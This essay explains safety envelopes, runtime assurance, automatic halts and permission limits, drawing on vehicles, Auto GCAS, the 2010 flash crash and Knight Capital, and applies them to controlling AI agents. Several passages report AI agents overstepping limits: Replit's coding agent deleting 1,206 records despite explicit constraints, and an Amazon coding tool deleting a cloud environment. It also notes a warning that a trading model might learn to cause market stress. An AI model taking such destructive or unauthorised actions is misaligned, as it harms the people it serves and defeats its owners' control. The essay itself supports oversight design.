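A manager who sets a $200 limit on a company card does not have to watch or approve each purchase, because the bank's computer will refuse any larger payment at any hour. Engineers use the term *safety envelope* for a set of conditions, fixed in advance, within which a system may act freely. If the system reaches the edge of the envelope, something else overrides it.

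### How a safety envelope works

Take a driverless van travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). To keep it from hitting anything ahead, its engineers would:

1. choose variables that the van can measure, in this case its speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle;
2. set a boundary, which is the shortest distance at which the van can still stop;
3. have a monitor compare the two variables with the boundary many times a second;
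4. have a simpler program take over at the boundary and apply the brakes.

The boundary comes from the stopping distance:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

If the brakes slow the van by 6 metres per second every second, the result depends heavily on who or what applies them.

| | Reaction time | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
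| Machine | 0.1 seconds | 2 m | 33.3 m | 35.3 m |
| Person | 1.5 seconds | 30 m | 33.3 m | 63.3 m |

If a pallet fell onto the road 50 metres ahead, the machine would stop almost 15 metres short of it, while the person would hit it at about 46 km/h. To stop within the machine's 35.3 metres, the person could drive at no more than 48 km/h, so a company that relied on human reactions would have to slow the van by a third.

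The van must obey the rule at each moment and also remain able to obey it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, separate allowed states, in which a system has not yet broken a rule, from safe states, in which it can still avoid breaking one. A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph has not hit anything, but it cannot stop in time. The simpler program therefore has to take over at the edge of the safe states, well before any harm occurs. The engineers should also add a margin, because a van moving at 20 metres per second travels 2 metres between checks if its monitor checks ten times a second.

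Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces it to the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller runs the system in normal operation and a simpler, verified controller takes over when safety is at risk. The van's driving software might be a neural network that nobody can fully check, but its engineers can still give a guarantee about collisions if they verify the monitor, the switch and the braking program. They do not have to repeat that verification each time they update the network.

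Runtime assurance can greatly reduce the work of verifying a neural network controller. According to Hobbs and colleagues, designers of commercial aircraft must show that any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours leaves the aircraft safe. A thousand aircraft would have to fly continuously for 114 years to accumulate a billion hours, so test flights alone could not establish this for a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance still requires some confidence in the main controller.

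The backup also needs a safe state to bring the system to. A van can stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its backup might circle at a safe height. Some backups stay in control until the system meets a set condition, and others return control as soon as the danger has passed. A third design changes the main controller's command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe, without ever taking over completely. For example, it might let the van accelerate less than its driving software requested.

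### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has the best-documented success with this design, on aircraft flown by people. In late 2014, its F-16 fighters began to carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which guards against crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to the web page *Auto GCAS* by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA.

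Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the system rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot does not have to do anything, but can override it.

Hobbs and colleagues describe how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. He passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him to recover as he passed 12,500 feet, again at 11,000 and again at 9,000. At the average rate of descent, the three calls took about four seconds. Auto GCAS took over around the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

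The instructor had noticed the danger, understood it and decided what to do in time, but he lacked causal power because he could not reach the student's controls. The student was unconscious and could not use them.

Auto GCAS waits until the last moment because fighter pilots often dive and fly low on purpose. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command says the system should be designed to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Activating earlier would interrupt manoeuvres that the pilot had under control and give pilots a reason to switch it off. Auto GCAS delays only as long as its recovery manoeuvre will still work, whereas Uber's test car delayed for a fixed second regardless of how much time it had.

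Published counts of aircraft and pilots saved differ slightly. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave the company's figures as a minimum when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

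These counts come from organisations that built or use the system, and each depends on a judgement about what would otherwise have happened. That judgement is easy to accept when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive. The laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes is harder to assess, because a dozen saves cannot establish a percentage without a count of the crashes the system failed to prevent.

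The task also suits an envelope unusually well because the ground does not move, engineers can map it beforehand, and one manoeuvre is the right response in almost every case. Hobbs and colleagues point out that Auto GCAS supervises a human pilot, whereas engineers now want similar protection against the mistakes of autonomous controllers. In April 2026, the US Air Force Test Pilot School tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* announces the tests but does not report how the rules performed.

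### From vehicles to software

Some vehicle rules come with a mathematical proof. Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, gives the example of a rule that a car must stay far enough behind the one in front to stop safely, even if that car brakes as hard as is physically feasible. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second and brake equally well, the gap only has to cover the 2 metres that the following car travels before its brakes engage. If the car in front can brake at 8 metres per second every second, it stops in 25 metres, so the gap has to be 10.3 metres:

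35.3 − 25 = 10.3

Cars that all follow such a rule will never run into each other unless one stops faster than the rule assumes, for example by hitting a stationary lorry.

Nobody has an equation like this for most software. A simple threshold that stops all activity, like those stock exchanges use, needs no equation, but Manheim considers it a much weaker guarantee. He proposes a compromise, the *dynamic safety envelope*. Software monitors the surroundings for changes and adjusts the limits or sends a request for help, and people revise the limits over hours or days as they learn what has changed. The supervised system still makes individual decisions at its own speed.

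Manheim's example is a program that bans accounts for spreading automated propaganda and learns from the accounts it sees. An attacker could run fake accounts designed to teach it to ban genuine users. A second program could look for sudden changes in how the flagged accounts behave. If it found one, the system could stop learning from the new accounts until a person had reviewed them. Limits set in advance might also forbid the program to ban certain kinds of account without human review.

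This gives people a manageable job. One person could not review all 5,000 accounts that a platform bans each day, but could investigate two unusual changes a week. The weak point is the program that detects the changes, because a patient attacker might alter the fake accounts too gradually to trigger it. Manheim claims only that the approach could make systems marginally safer, and he knew of no existing system of this kind when he wrote. He also suggests that an industry body or a regulator could set the limits, so that the company running the system would not alone decide how strict they are.

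### Letting software do what people can undo

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes that an accountable person define an *action envelope* for software that defends a company's computers. The envelope contains actions that someone can reverse within a time the organisation can tolerate. The software takes these actions at machine speed, and people audit a sample of them afterwards. All other actions wait for approval, and if one cannot wait, the software may not take it.

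An agent might notice a sales laptop sending 50 customer files a second to an unknown address at three in the morning. If the agent is allowed to isolate the laptop from the network and does so within two seconds, the company loses about 100 more files. If it has to wait 20 minutes for an analyst, the company loses 60,000.

The agent will sometimes be wrong. If nine alarms out of ten are false, and each costs an employee 20 minutes without a network, the company gives up three hours of work for every theft it interrupts. Many companies would accept that. But if the agent were allowed to erase suspect laptops, it would erase nine innocent employees' work for every thief it stopped, along with the evidence of the theft. The owner might therefore set these permissions:

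| Action | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rank alerts by urgency | Always | Changes nothing on the network |
| Block an outside address for 30 minutes | At once | The block ends by itself |
| Isolate a staff laptop | At once, up to three at a time | Staff have tested how to reconnect it |
| Isolate the server that takes customers' orders | After approval | Nobody has tested how to restore it |
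| Delete data | Never | Nobody may be able to recover it |
| Change these permissions | Never | Only the owner may do so |

The entries for blocking addresses, ranking alerts and isolating machines follow Ghanem, who would let software isolate a live server at machine speed only if someone has tested automatic restoration. An untested backup may prove incomplete when the company needs it.

Besides reversibility, Ghanem asks how severe a mistake would be, whether the decision can wait for a competent person, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the software's inputs. The detailed rule is looser than the definition of the envelope. Read literally, it lets software take an urgent, irreversible action if an independent check can verify it. An owner who adopts the rule should decide whether to accept that exception. Ghanem leaves the thresholds to the owner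 and presents the framework's main claims as hypotheses for others to test.

### Orders that software can enforce

An owner's limits are weak if they exist only as instructions to the agent. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells a case, first reported by Fortune, in which an investor spent days building a product with Replit's coding agent. He wrote his main constraints in capital letters, but on the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives. If the database had blocked all deletion requests from the agent's account, the records would have survived however the agent interpreted its instructions.

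Military researchers have considered how to write orders that software can act on. Salmond and colleagues expect computer-network operations to run partly at machine speed. They propose that commanders record their intent and the scope of a software agent's authority in a form that machines can interpret, such as a set of goals or a structured list of tasks. Each agent would then plan, act and check its own progress within a small part of the network.

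For the company's security agent, such an order might look like this:

- *Purpose:* stop customer files from leaving the company.
- *Place:* the 40 laptops in the sales office.
- *Permitted actions:* isolate a laptop or reconnect it.
- *Limit:* three laptops at a time, for 30 minutes each.
- *Expiry:* Friday at 6 pm.

An ordinary program can enforce every line except the purpose. It can refuse a request to isolate a laptop in the accounts office, or any request made on Saturday, but it cannot determine whether isolating a particular sales laptop will help protect customer files. The agent has to interpret the purpose, and the other lines limit the damage if it does so badly.

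Salmond and colleagues have not built or tested such a system. They acknowledge that it would mean deliberately giving authority and responsibility to machines, which they call "perhaps confronting". Even if an order like this works, the person who writes it may not have exercised enough control to satisfy moral and legal demands.

### When nobody can measure the danger

An envelope can only limit measurable variables. A van can measure its distance from a wall, but no instrument can measure whether an email will mislead a customer. The owner of an email agent might instead limit it to 50 messages an hour, all to existing customers. The agent could still send 50 misleading messages an hour, and the limit would block a 51st even if it were harmless.

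The owner can do better by taking away the agent's means of doing harm. An agent that can write drafts but not send them cannot mislead a customer by email, so nobody has to measure how misleading its drafts are. This makes the agent less useful, because an employee has to send every message.

Measurements can also be wrong, like the false angle readings that triggered MCAS on the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft. An automatic response is no more reliable than the measurement that triggers it. Designers can have the system compare several sensors, and can choose beforehand what it will do when the sensors disagree. A van might slow down, but an aircraft near the ground may have no equally safe option.

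### When designers miss a situation

The van's 35.3-metre boundary assumes dry brakes and a dry road. On a wet road that halved its braking, the van would need 68.7 metres to stop. If the backup took over at 35.3 metres, as designed, the van would reach the obstacle at about 51 km/h, even though the monitor and the braking program had both worked correctly.

Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from the model. They suggest building the uncertainty into the model. The van's engineers could assume the worst braking they consider plausible and set the boundary at 68.7 metres in all weather. The van would then be safe in the rain, but on dry roads it would often brake for obstacles it could easily have avoided. The engineers could instead have the van measure how slippery the road is and adjust the boundary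 to match, but this would again require a reliable measurement.

A worse mistake is to leave a danger out of the rules, as Uber's engineers did with pedestrians outside crosswalks. Ghanem argues that no automated check can detect a harm that the specification permits, because the check compares the system's behaviour with that same specification. Only the person or organisation the system serves can say that the specification is wrong.

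Software designers can forbid every action they have not explicitly allowed. If nobody thought about whether an agent should be able to cancel the company's insurance, the agent cannot cancel it, and the omission causes only a delay. Vehicle designers lack this defence because a van can still end up in a situation they did not foresee.

But a strict list of permissions will block useful work, and its owner will come under pressure to relax it. Ghanem proposes that a person approve and record each expansion of what the system may do. People may also be poor at writing limits. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote rules did worse than those who decided on every request, although a company's security staff might write better rules.

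### When permitted steps add up to harm

Limits on single actions can fail to control their combined effect. An agent allowed to pay any invoice under $500 could pay 200 in a day and spend almost $100,000. Huang gives the example of a record that shows 47 approvals but not what they lead to.

The owner could solve the simplest version of the problem by capping total payments at $2,000 a day across all of the company's agents, so that 50 of them could not spend $2,000 each. Other combinations are harder to foresee. For example, an agent with permission to read the customer list and send files to a supplier could leak the list, though either permission alone is harmless. The owner could add a rule that an agent which has read customer data may not send anything outside the company for the rest of the task, but such rules only cover combinations that someone has thought of.

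Checking whole plans may catch other problems. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* observes that most runtime assurance protects the vehicle from immediate dangers such as a collision. It proposes checking whether each high-level command leaves the rest of the mission achievable. A delivery van might drive a detour safely and still end up without enough charge to finish its round. The proposed check would test the detour against the van's remaining stops, the areas it must avoid and its remaining budget before accepting it.

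This is easier for a delivery round than for office work, because the van's software can list the stops and calculate the energy. Huang describes a comparable idea from Google DeepMind, in which an agent's plan includes a statement of permitted authority at each boundary between tasks. The statement derives from the overall task, so a subtask cannot acquire wider powers than its purpose requires. Under the framework, people should also delegate only tasks whose outcome software can verify. That is sound advice for converting 1,000 files to a new format, but it would rule out much of what people want agents to do, such as planning a conference or answering complaints, where nobody can write down in advance exactly what a good result looks like. In the essay, Huang argues for control over outcomes but does not report a test of it.

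### When undoing an action does not undo its effects

A person can reconnect an isolated computer in seconds, but the harm done while it was offline may be permanent. If the computer belonged to a pharmacist, a patient may have gone home without medicine. Huang reports that an Amazon coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment, which led to a 13-hour outage. Rebuilding the environment could not undo the disruption to customers. Salmond and colleagues warn that small changes by network defenders can interrupt critical services or permanently destroy data.

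Owners can reduce this problem by classifying actions by their effects instead of by the command used. Isolating a receptionist's laptop and isolating the computer that runs a ward's drug pumps require the same command, but only the first belongs in an envelope of reversible actions. The hospital therefore needs an accurate list of what each computer does, updated whenever staff move equipment. If a computer is missing from the list, the agent should have to ask before isolating it.

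The time limit in Ghanem's definition also helps, if the owner bases it on the needs of the people affected and not on the software. A shop might tolerate an hour without its order system at night but only five minutes at midday, so the same action could be inside the envelope at night and outside it at midday.

Even a careful time limit does not protect against disclosure. If an agent makes a private folder public and then makes it private again a second later, anyone who copied the files in that second still has them. Permission to publish therefore belongs in the same category as permission to delete, even though a single click appears to reverse publication.

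## Automatic halts and deliberate slowing

Several systems can together cause harm even when each stays within its own limits. An *automatic halt* guards against this by stopping or pausing activity, without waiting for a person, when a measured value such as a price crosses a threshold. The best measurements of machine-speed failures and halts come from financial markets, because exchanges record the time of every order.

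### How automated systems set each other off

In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were using programs to price the same biology textbook. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to undercut it slightly. The other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's, probably because its owner did not have the book and planned to buy the rival's copy for any customer who ordered one. After each program had responded once, the price had changed by a factor of:

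0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268

The price therefore rose by about 27% a round and passed $23 million before anyone stepped in. A price starting at $100 takes 52 rounds to get that high. The programs changed their prices about once a day, so the sellers had weeks to notice. Programs that responded every millisecond would reach $23 million in about a twentieth of a second.

Falling prices can feed on themselves in the same way. Suppose a $1 fall in a share's price causes some programs to sell, and their sales push the price down by another 50 cents. That fall causes further sales, which take off another 25 cents, and so on. The total fall is:

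first fall ÷ (1 − share passed on) = $1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = $2

If each fall caused another 90% as large, a first fall of $1 would lead to a total fall of $10. If each caused another at least as large as itself, the falls would continue until something broke the loop. Testing one program alone will not reveal this fault, because it depends on how the other programs respond.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

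On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate US futures and share trading, investigated together. The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) traces the crash to the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the share prices of 500 large companies. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote its account of the main steps:

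- *2:32 pm:* A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.
- *2:32 to 2:45 pm:* High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts as the price fell.
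- *2:45:28 pm:* Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained, less than 1% of the morning's level. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds.
- *2:45:33 pm:* Trading resumed, the price steadied, and it soon began to rise.
- *3:08 pm:* The E-Mini was almost back to its earlier price.

The rule about volume helped create a feedback loop. High-frequency traders soon began selling the contracts to one another, which the regulators compared to passing a hot potato (quoted in Mother Jones, 2010). This raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, a program with a 9% target sells 1,800 in the next. If the same contracts pass back and forth until the volume reaches 100,000, it sells 9,000. The fund's program sold more as volume rose, as if the extra volume meant that the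 market could absorb more selling.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. Using records that identified each trading account, they found that these traders were much more likely than traditional dealers to take the last 100 contracts available at a price just before the price moved. In a calm market this speeds up a small price change by a few milliseconds, but when almost everyone is selling, it uses up the remaining buy orders faster.

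*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) summarises an analysis by the data company Nanex, which disputed that the fund was to blame. Nanex argued that the program did not push the price down, because it waited for buyers to accept its offers. It gave more importance to a flood of price quotes and to delays in the data that traders received. It also pointed out that the program made most of its sales after the price had reached its lowest point. The regulators' figures are consistent with that, since 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold when trading paused.

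During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not execute any, according to IFM (2011). The pause was meant to prevent a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. One event cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, because a 5% fall might have attracted buyers anyway. But with so few buy orders left, even a modest sale could have pushed the price much lower. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* also reports that the fund's program kept selling until 2:51 pm while the price rose. This suggests that the return of buyers mattered more than any reduction in selling by the largest seller.

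A halt in one market can fail to stop disruption in the markets connected to it. The pause covered only the E-Mini, and many individual shares and funds kept falling afterwards, partly because earlier falls had triggered stop-loss orders from ordinary investors. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

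### Price jumps that end within 1.5 seconds

In a preprint, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for every case in which a price moved at least ten times in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or more than ten for every trading day. Some lasted only 25 milliseconds, while a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) argue that people lose the ability to intervene at these speeds and that a different kind of market behaviour takes over.

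Events longer than a second followed the usual statistical pattern of price changes, with many small ones and progressively fewer large ones. The pattern broke down as the researchers included shorter events. They explain this with a model in which each trader picks a strategy based on recent price movements. A program that must act in milliseconds can consider only a few of them. If traders consider three past movements, the model allows 16 strategies, so 100 traders would average about six per strategy and move the price together. If they consider nine, it allows 1,024 strategies, and few traders would share one. Quadrupling the number of traders makes price swings four times as large in the crowded market but only twice as large in the uncrowded one.

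Two later analyses offer simpler explanations. Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 such events from four volatile months and attributed about 68% to intermarket sweep orders, which an exchange executes at once without checking other exchanges for better prices. US rules required a trader using one to honour only the best price displayed on each exchange. Suppose buyers on one exchange offer $50.00, $49.80 and $49.50 for 100 shares each, while buyers on another offer $50.00 for 100 shares and $49.95 for 500 more. A trader could sell 100 shares on the second exchange and 300 on the first. The price on the first would drop by 1%, even though buyers on the second were still offering $49.95. A single seller can therefore cause such a drop without any programs reacting to each other.

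Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, studied 100 frequently traded US shares and found 526 such events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The largest price jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices usually widened before an event began. They conclude that traders had probably cancelled standing orders, leaving so few that an ordinary trade could move the price a long way. Either people or programs could have cancelled the orders. Henrichs and colleagues lacked the full record of standing orders, so they do not rule out other causes. The rise between the two years is weak evidence of a trend, because 444 of the 2021 events were in one airline's shares on a single day.

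The count is therefore much better supported than the idea of a market run by machines reacting to each other. The dispute affects the choice of remedy. If Golub and colleagues are right, regulators should change the rules on orders, and if Henrichs and colleagues are right, exchanges need more standing orders. Whatever the cause, an event that lasts a few hundred milliseconds is too short for a person to intervene.

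### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million to a software error that people had time to stop. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes what happened.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter that stopped the function when an order was complete, and had not tested the function again. When the signal reached the eighth server,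 the old function started sending orders and kept sending them after the customer's order was complete.

The first warnings came at about 8:01 am, when an internal system began sending staff 97 emails that named the router and an error in the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

The router then turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, almost 1,500 a second, at an eventual cost of about $10 million a minute. Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening, but their monitoring tool sent no alerts, did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then began failing in the same way as the eighth.

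The individual trades were too fast for anyone to approve, but the failure lasted long enough for staff to intervene. They noticed it early and spent the rest of the time trying to understand it while the router kept trading. They could have disconnected the router without knowing the cause, but that would have delayed customers' orders, and Knight had no procedure for when its technology staff should accept that delay.

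### Checks before each trade

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure in November 2010. Its market access rule requires firms that trade directly on exchanges to have automatic checks that can refuse an order before it reaches the market. The checks must be reasonably designed to stop:

- orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit;
- orders whose price or size is clearly wrong, either singly or over a short period;
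- orders that appear to be duplicates.

The firm must also review the checks regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

Knight had some of these checks, but they came before the router, which created the faulty orders. The SEC said the firm needed a check at the last point before orders reached the market, such as one that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If the router had received an order for 1,000 shares and had already bought 1,000, that check would have refused its next order.

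Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. At the average rate over the 45 minutes, an automatic limit would have taken effect in less than a second:

$2 million ÷ ($6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds) = 0.8 seconds

The limit would sometimes have blocked legitimate trades too, but that harm would have been small compared with the actual loss. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The rule had been in force for a year when the failure occurred, and Knight had reviewed its own controls and concluded that it complied. In those reviews, it mostly confirmed that the existing checks worked and did not consider what would happen if the router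 itself failed.

### Price bands and 24 August 2015

After the 2010 crash, US exchanges introduced price bands for individual shares and funds. For large companies, the band is normally 5% above and below the average price of the last five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If the price stays stuck at the edge for 15 seconds, the exchanges pause trading in that share for five minutes to give buyers time to arrive.

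The first severe test of the price bands came on 24 August 2015, after markets fell worldwide. Before US trading opened, the most heavily traded US fund had dropped more than 5% below its previous close, and the E-Mini had fallen to its 5% limit, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). The bands then caused 1,278 trading halts that day.

Most of them involved exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and can themselves be traded like shares. Dealers keep such a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying when it is too cheap and selling when it is too expensive. But safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange had delayed the opening of many shares. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that nearly half of the securities that the funds held did not start trading on time. If a fund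 held 20 shares and only 11 had opened, a dealer could not tell what the fund was worth. A cautious dealer would offer a very low price or none at all, which pushed the fund's price towards the edge of its band. Once the exchanges had halted the fund, traders could no longer use its price to value other assets.

The delayed openings cannot explain all of that morning's price swings, because a fund that tracks companies listed on Nasdaq, a different exchange, also swung wildly. Press accounts differ on which products were halted. Markets Media cites an estimate that about 85% of the halts involved exchange-traded funds, while The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that all 1,278 were in 327 exchange-traded products. Both figures support the view that the halts fell mainly on products whose prices depended on other prices.

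### Whether halts spread disruption

Some people in the fund industry concluded that there had been too many halts. In InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*, Browne, an executive, argues that fewer halts would let supply and demand work better. His firm surveyed fund providers, dealers and exchange officials, who agreed that the rules should change but disagreed about how. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), who worked for the fund company BlackRock, wrote that the market functioned for most of the day despite disorder in the first hour. Fund companies had a commercial interest in blaming the rules, but the SEC's study also found that opening procedures and trading rules had made matters worse.

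The events of August 2015 are therefore good evidence that halts can spread disruption when they stop some products and leave closely linked ones trading. They are weaker evidence against halts in general, since nobody knows how far the funds would have fallen without them. In 2010, when individual shares had no such bands, some traded at a small fraction of their normal price.

Halts might also speed up selling before they take effect. An investor who expects trading to stop when the market has fallen 7% may sell at 6% to avoid being trapped, and those sales bring the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On two days in the first week, the market fell 5%, then reached the 7% threshold within ten minutes of trading resuming. The authorities withdrew the system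 after four days of trading.

The US has a similar system for the whole market, with 15-minute pauses when prices fall 7% and 13%. Falling prices triggered the first pause on four days in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, but never reached the second threshold. The wider gap may have given investors less reason to rush to sell. The evidence covers only six days in two very different markets, so it cannot show how strong the magnet effect is, but it does suggest that the second threshold should not be close to the first.

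AI could make halts more important. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar AI models might take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis. It also warned that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The committee presented both as possibilities rather than findings about existing systems. A price band would work the same way whatever caused the selling, because it responds only to the price.

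### Removing the reward for speed

A halt interrupts a fast market after something has gone wrong. Exchanges can also change the rules so that traders gain less by being fast.

Suppose a dealer is offering to buy a share for $10.00 when bad news cuts its value to $9.98. The dealer tries to cancel the offer, while a faster trader tries to sell to the dealer at the old price. Whoever's message arrives first wins, even if the margin is five millionths of a second. Dealers who expect to lose some of these races protect themselves by offering everyone slightly worse prices.

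A *speed bump* delays incoming orders. The US exchange IEX delays them by 350 millionths of a second, partly by sending them through 38 miles of coiled cable. During the delay, IEX can update certain standing orders to match new prices elsewhere, so a fast trader's order arrives too late to exploit the old price.

A *periodic batch auction* collects orders for a short period and then carries them out together at a single price. With an auction every tenth of a second, a trader who is five millionths of a second faster gains an advantage only if the auction closes within that tiny interval:

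0.000005 seconds ÷ 0.1 seconds = 1 in 20,000

In the other 19,999 cases, both messages join the same auction, and the dealer can cancel in time.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured these races using the London Stock Exchange's message records. A race took place about once a minute in a typical large company's shares and most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, although the average was much longer. Races accounted for about a fifth of trading, and the researchers estimated that ending them would lower investors' trading costs by 17%. They projected this figure from a market without speed bumps, so it does not show that any particular speed bump would achieve that reduction.

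A real speed bump in Canada had less encouraging results. In 2015, the TSX Alpha exchange began to delay most orders by a few thousandths of a second but exempted dealers posting new offers. Chen, Foley and colleagues found that dealers on that exchange benefited while trading conditions across the Canadian market got worse. A delay on one exchange changes what traders can do on the others, so the details of its design matter. Markets already had uneven delays. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) shows that trades made at different moments on several US exchanges reached the shared public record at the same time.

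Speed bumps and auctions do not give a person time to supervise a trade. IEX's delay is about 700 times shorter than the quarter of a second someone needs to press a key when a light comes on, and understanding a problem takes a pause of minutes. These measures may still reduce the pressure to build ever faster programs, which could make other safeguards easier to apply.

### Releasing a change in stages

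Some fast failures come from software updates that reach many computers at once. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. Its software expected 21 pieces of information but received 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled about 8.5 million computers, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks. Computers that kept crashing could not reliably download the correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand.

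A *staged release* limits this kind of damage by sending a change to a small group first and checking for problems before sending it to everyone else. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the computers, it might have disabled 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. The company adopted staged releases for such updates after the outage. It had previously sent them out quickly because they helped its software recognise new attacks, and delays leave customers exposed. In this case, making most customers wait an hour would have been enough to catch the fault, since the crashes began almost immediately.

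Knight had also released its code in stages, a few servers at a time over several days, but this did not expose the fault, which stayed dormant until customers sent the new type of order on 1 August. A first stage is useful only if the computers in it do the same work as the rest and someone checks the results before the release continues.

A company that gives its AI agents a new model or new instructions faces the same choice. It could start with two of its 200 agents and compare their work with the others' for a day. But a one-day trial will probably miss a mistake that the new version makes only at the end of the month.

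### What transfers to AI agents

*Rate limits* are the simplest measure to transfer. An owner can work out a suitable limit from the damage the organisation can tolerate and the time it takes to respond:

highest rate = tolerable number of mistakes ÷ time to notice and stop them

Suppose a shop's agent issues refunds, the shop can absorb 20 wrong ones, and its staff take half an hour to notice a problem and stop the agent. The shop should limit the agent to 40 refunds an hour. If customers need 300 an hour, the shop has to cut its response time to four minutes or accept more risk.

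A limit on how fast each agent sends messages can fail to stop a loop between two agents. If a shop's agent and a supplier's agent answer each other's emails once a minute from Friday evening to Sunday evening, each sends 2,880 messages without exceeding a limit of 60 an hour. The shop could add a rule that ends any conversation after 20 messages without a person taking part.

*Spending caps*, like the capital limits in the market access rule, have to measure the right quantity. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which an agent ran an office vending machine for Anthropic and sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. A later version, at the Wall Street Journal's offices, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A cap on purchases would have counted the price of the console but not the loss from giving it away, while a cap on total losses would have counted both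 the cubes and the console. Knight had automatic loss-based shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for its router.

*Pauses* transfer less well to agents. The five-second pause in 2010 worked without anyone finding the fault, because new buyers could arrive and other traders could change their orders. An agent that stops for five seconds and resumes with the same instructions and the same misunderstanding will repeat its mistake. A pause helps only if something changes before the agent restarts, such as a person correcting the instructions or software restoring the last good copy of the data. OpenAI interrupted its security test for two days before the Hugging Face intrusion, but resumed it without knowing the full extent of the problem.

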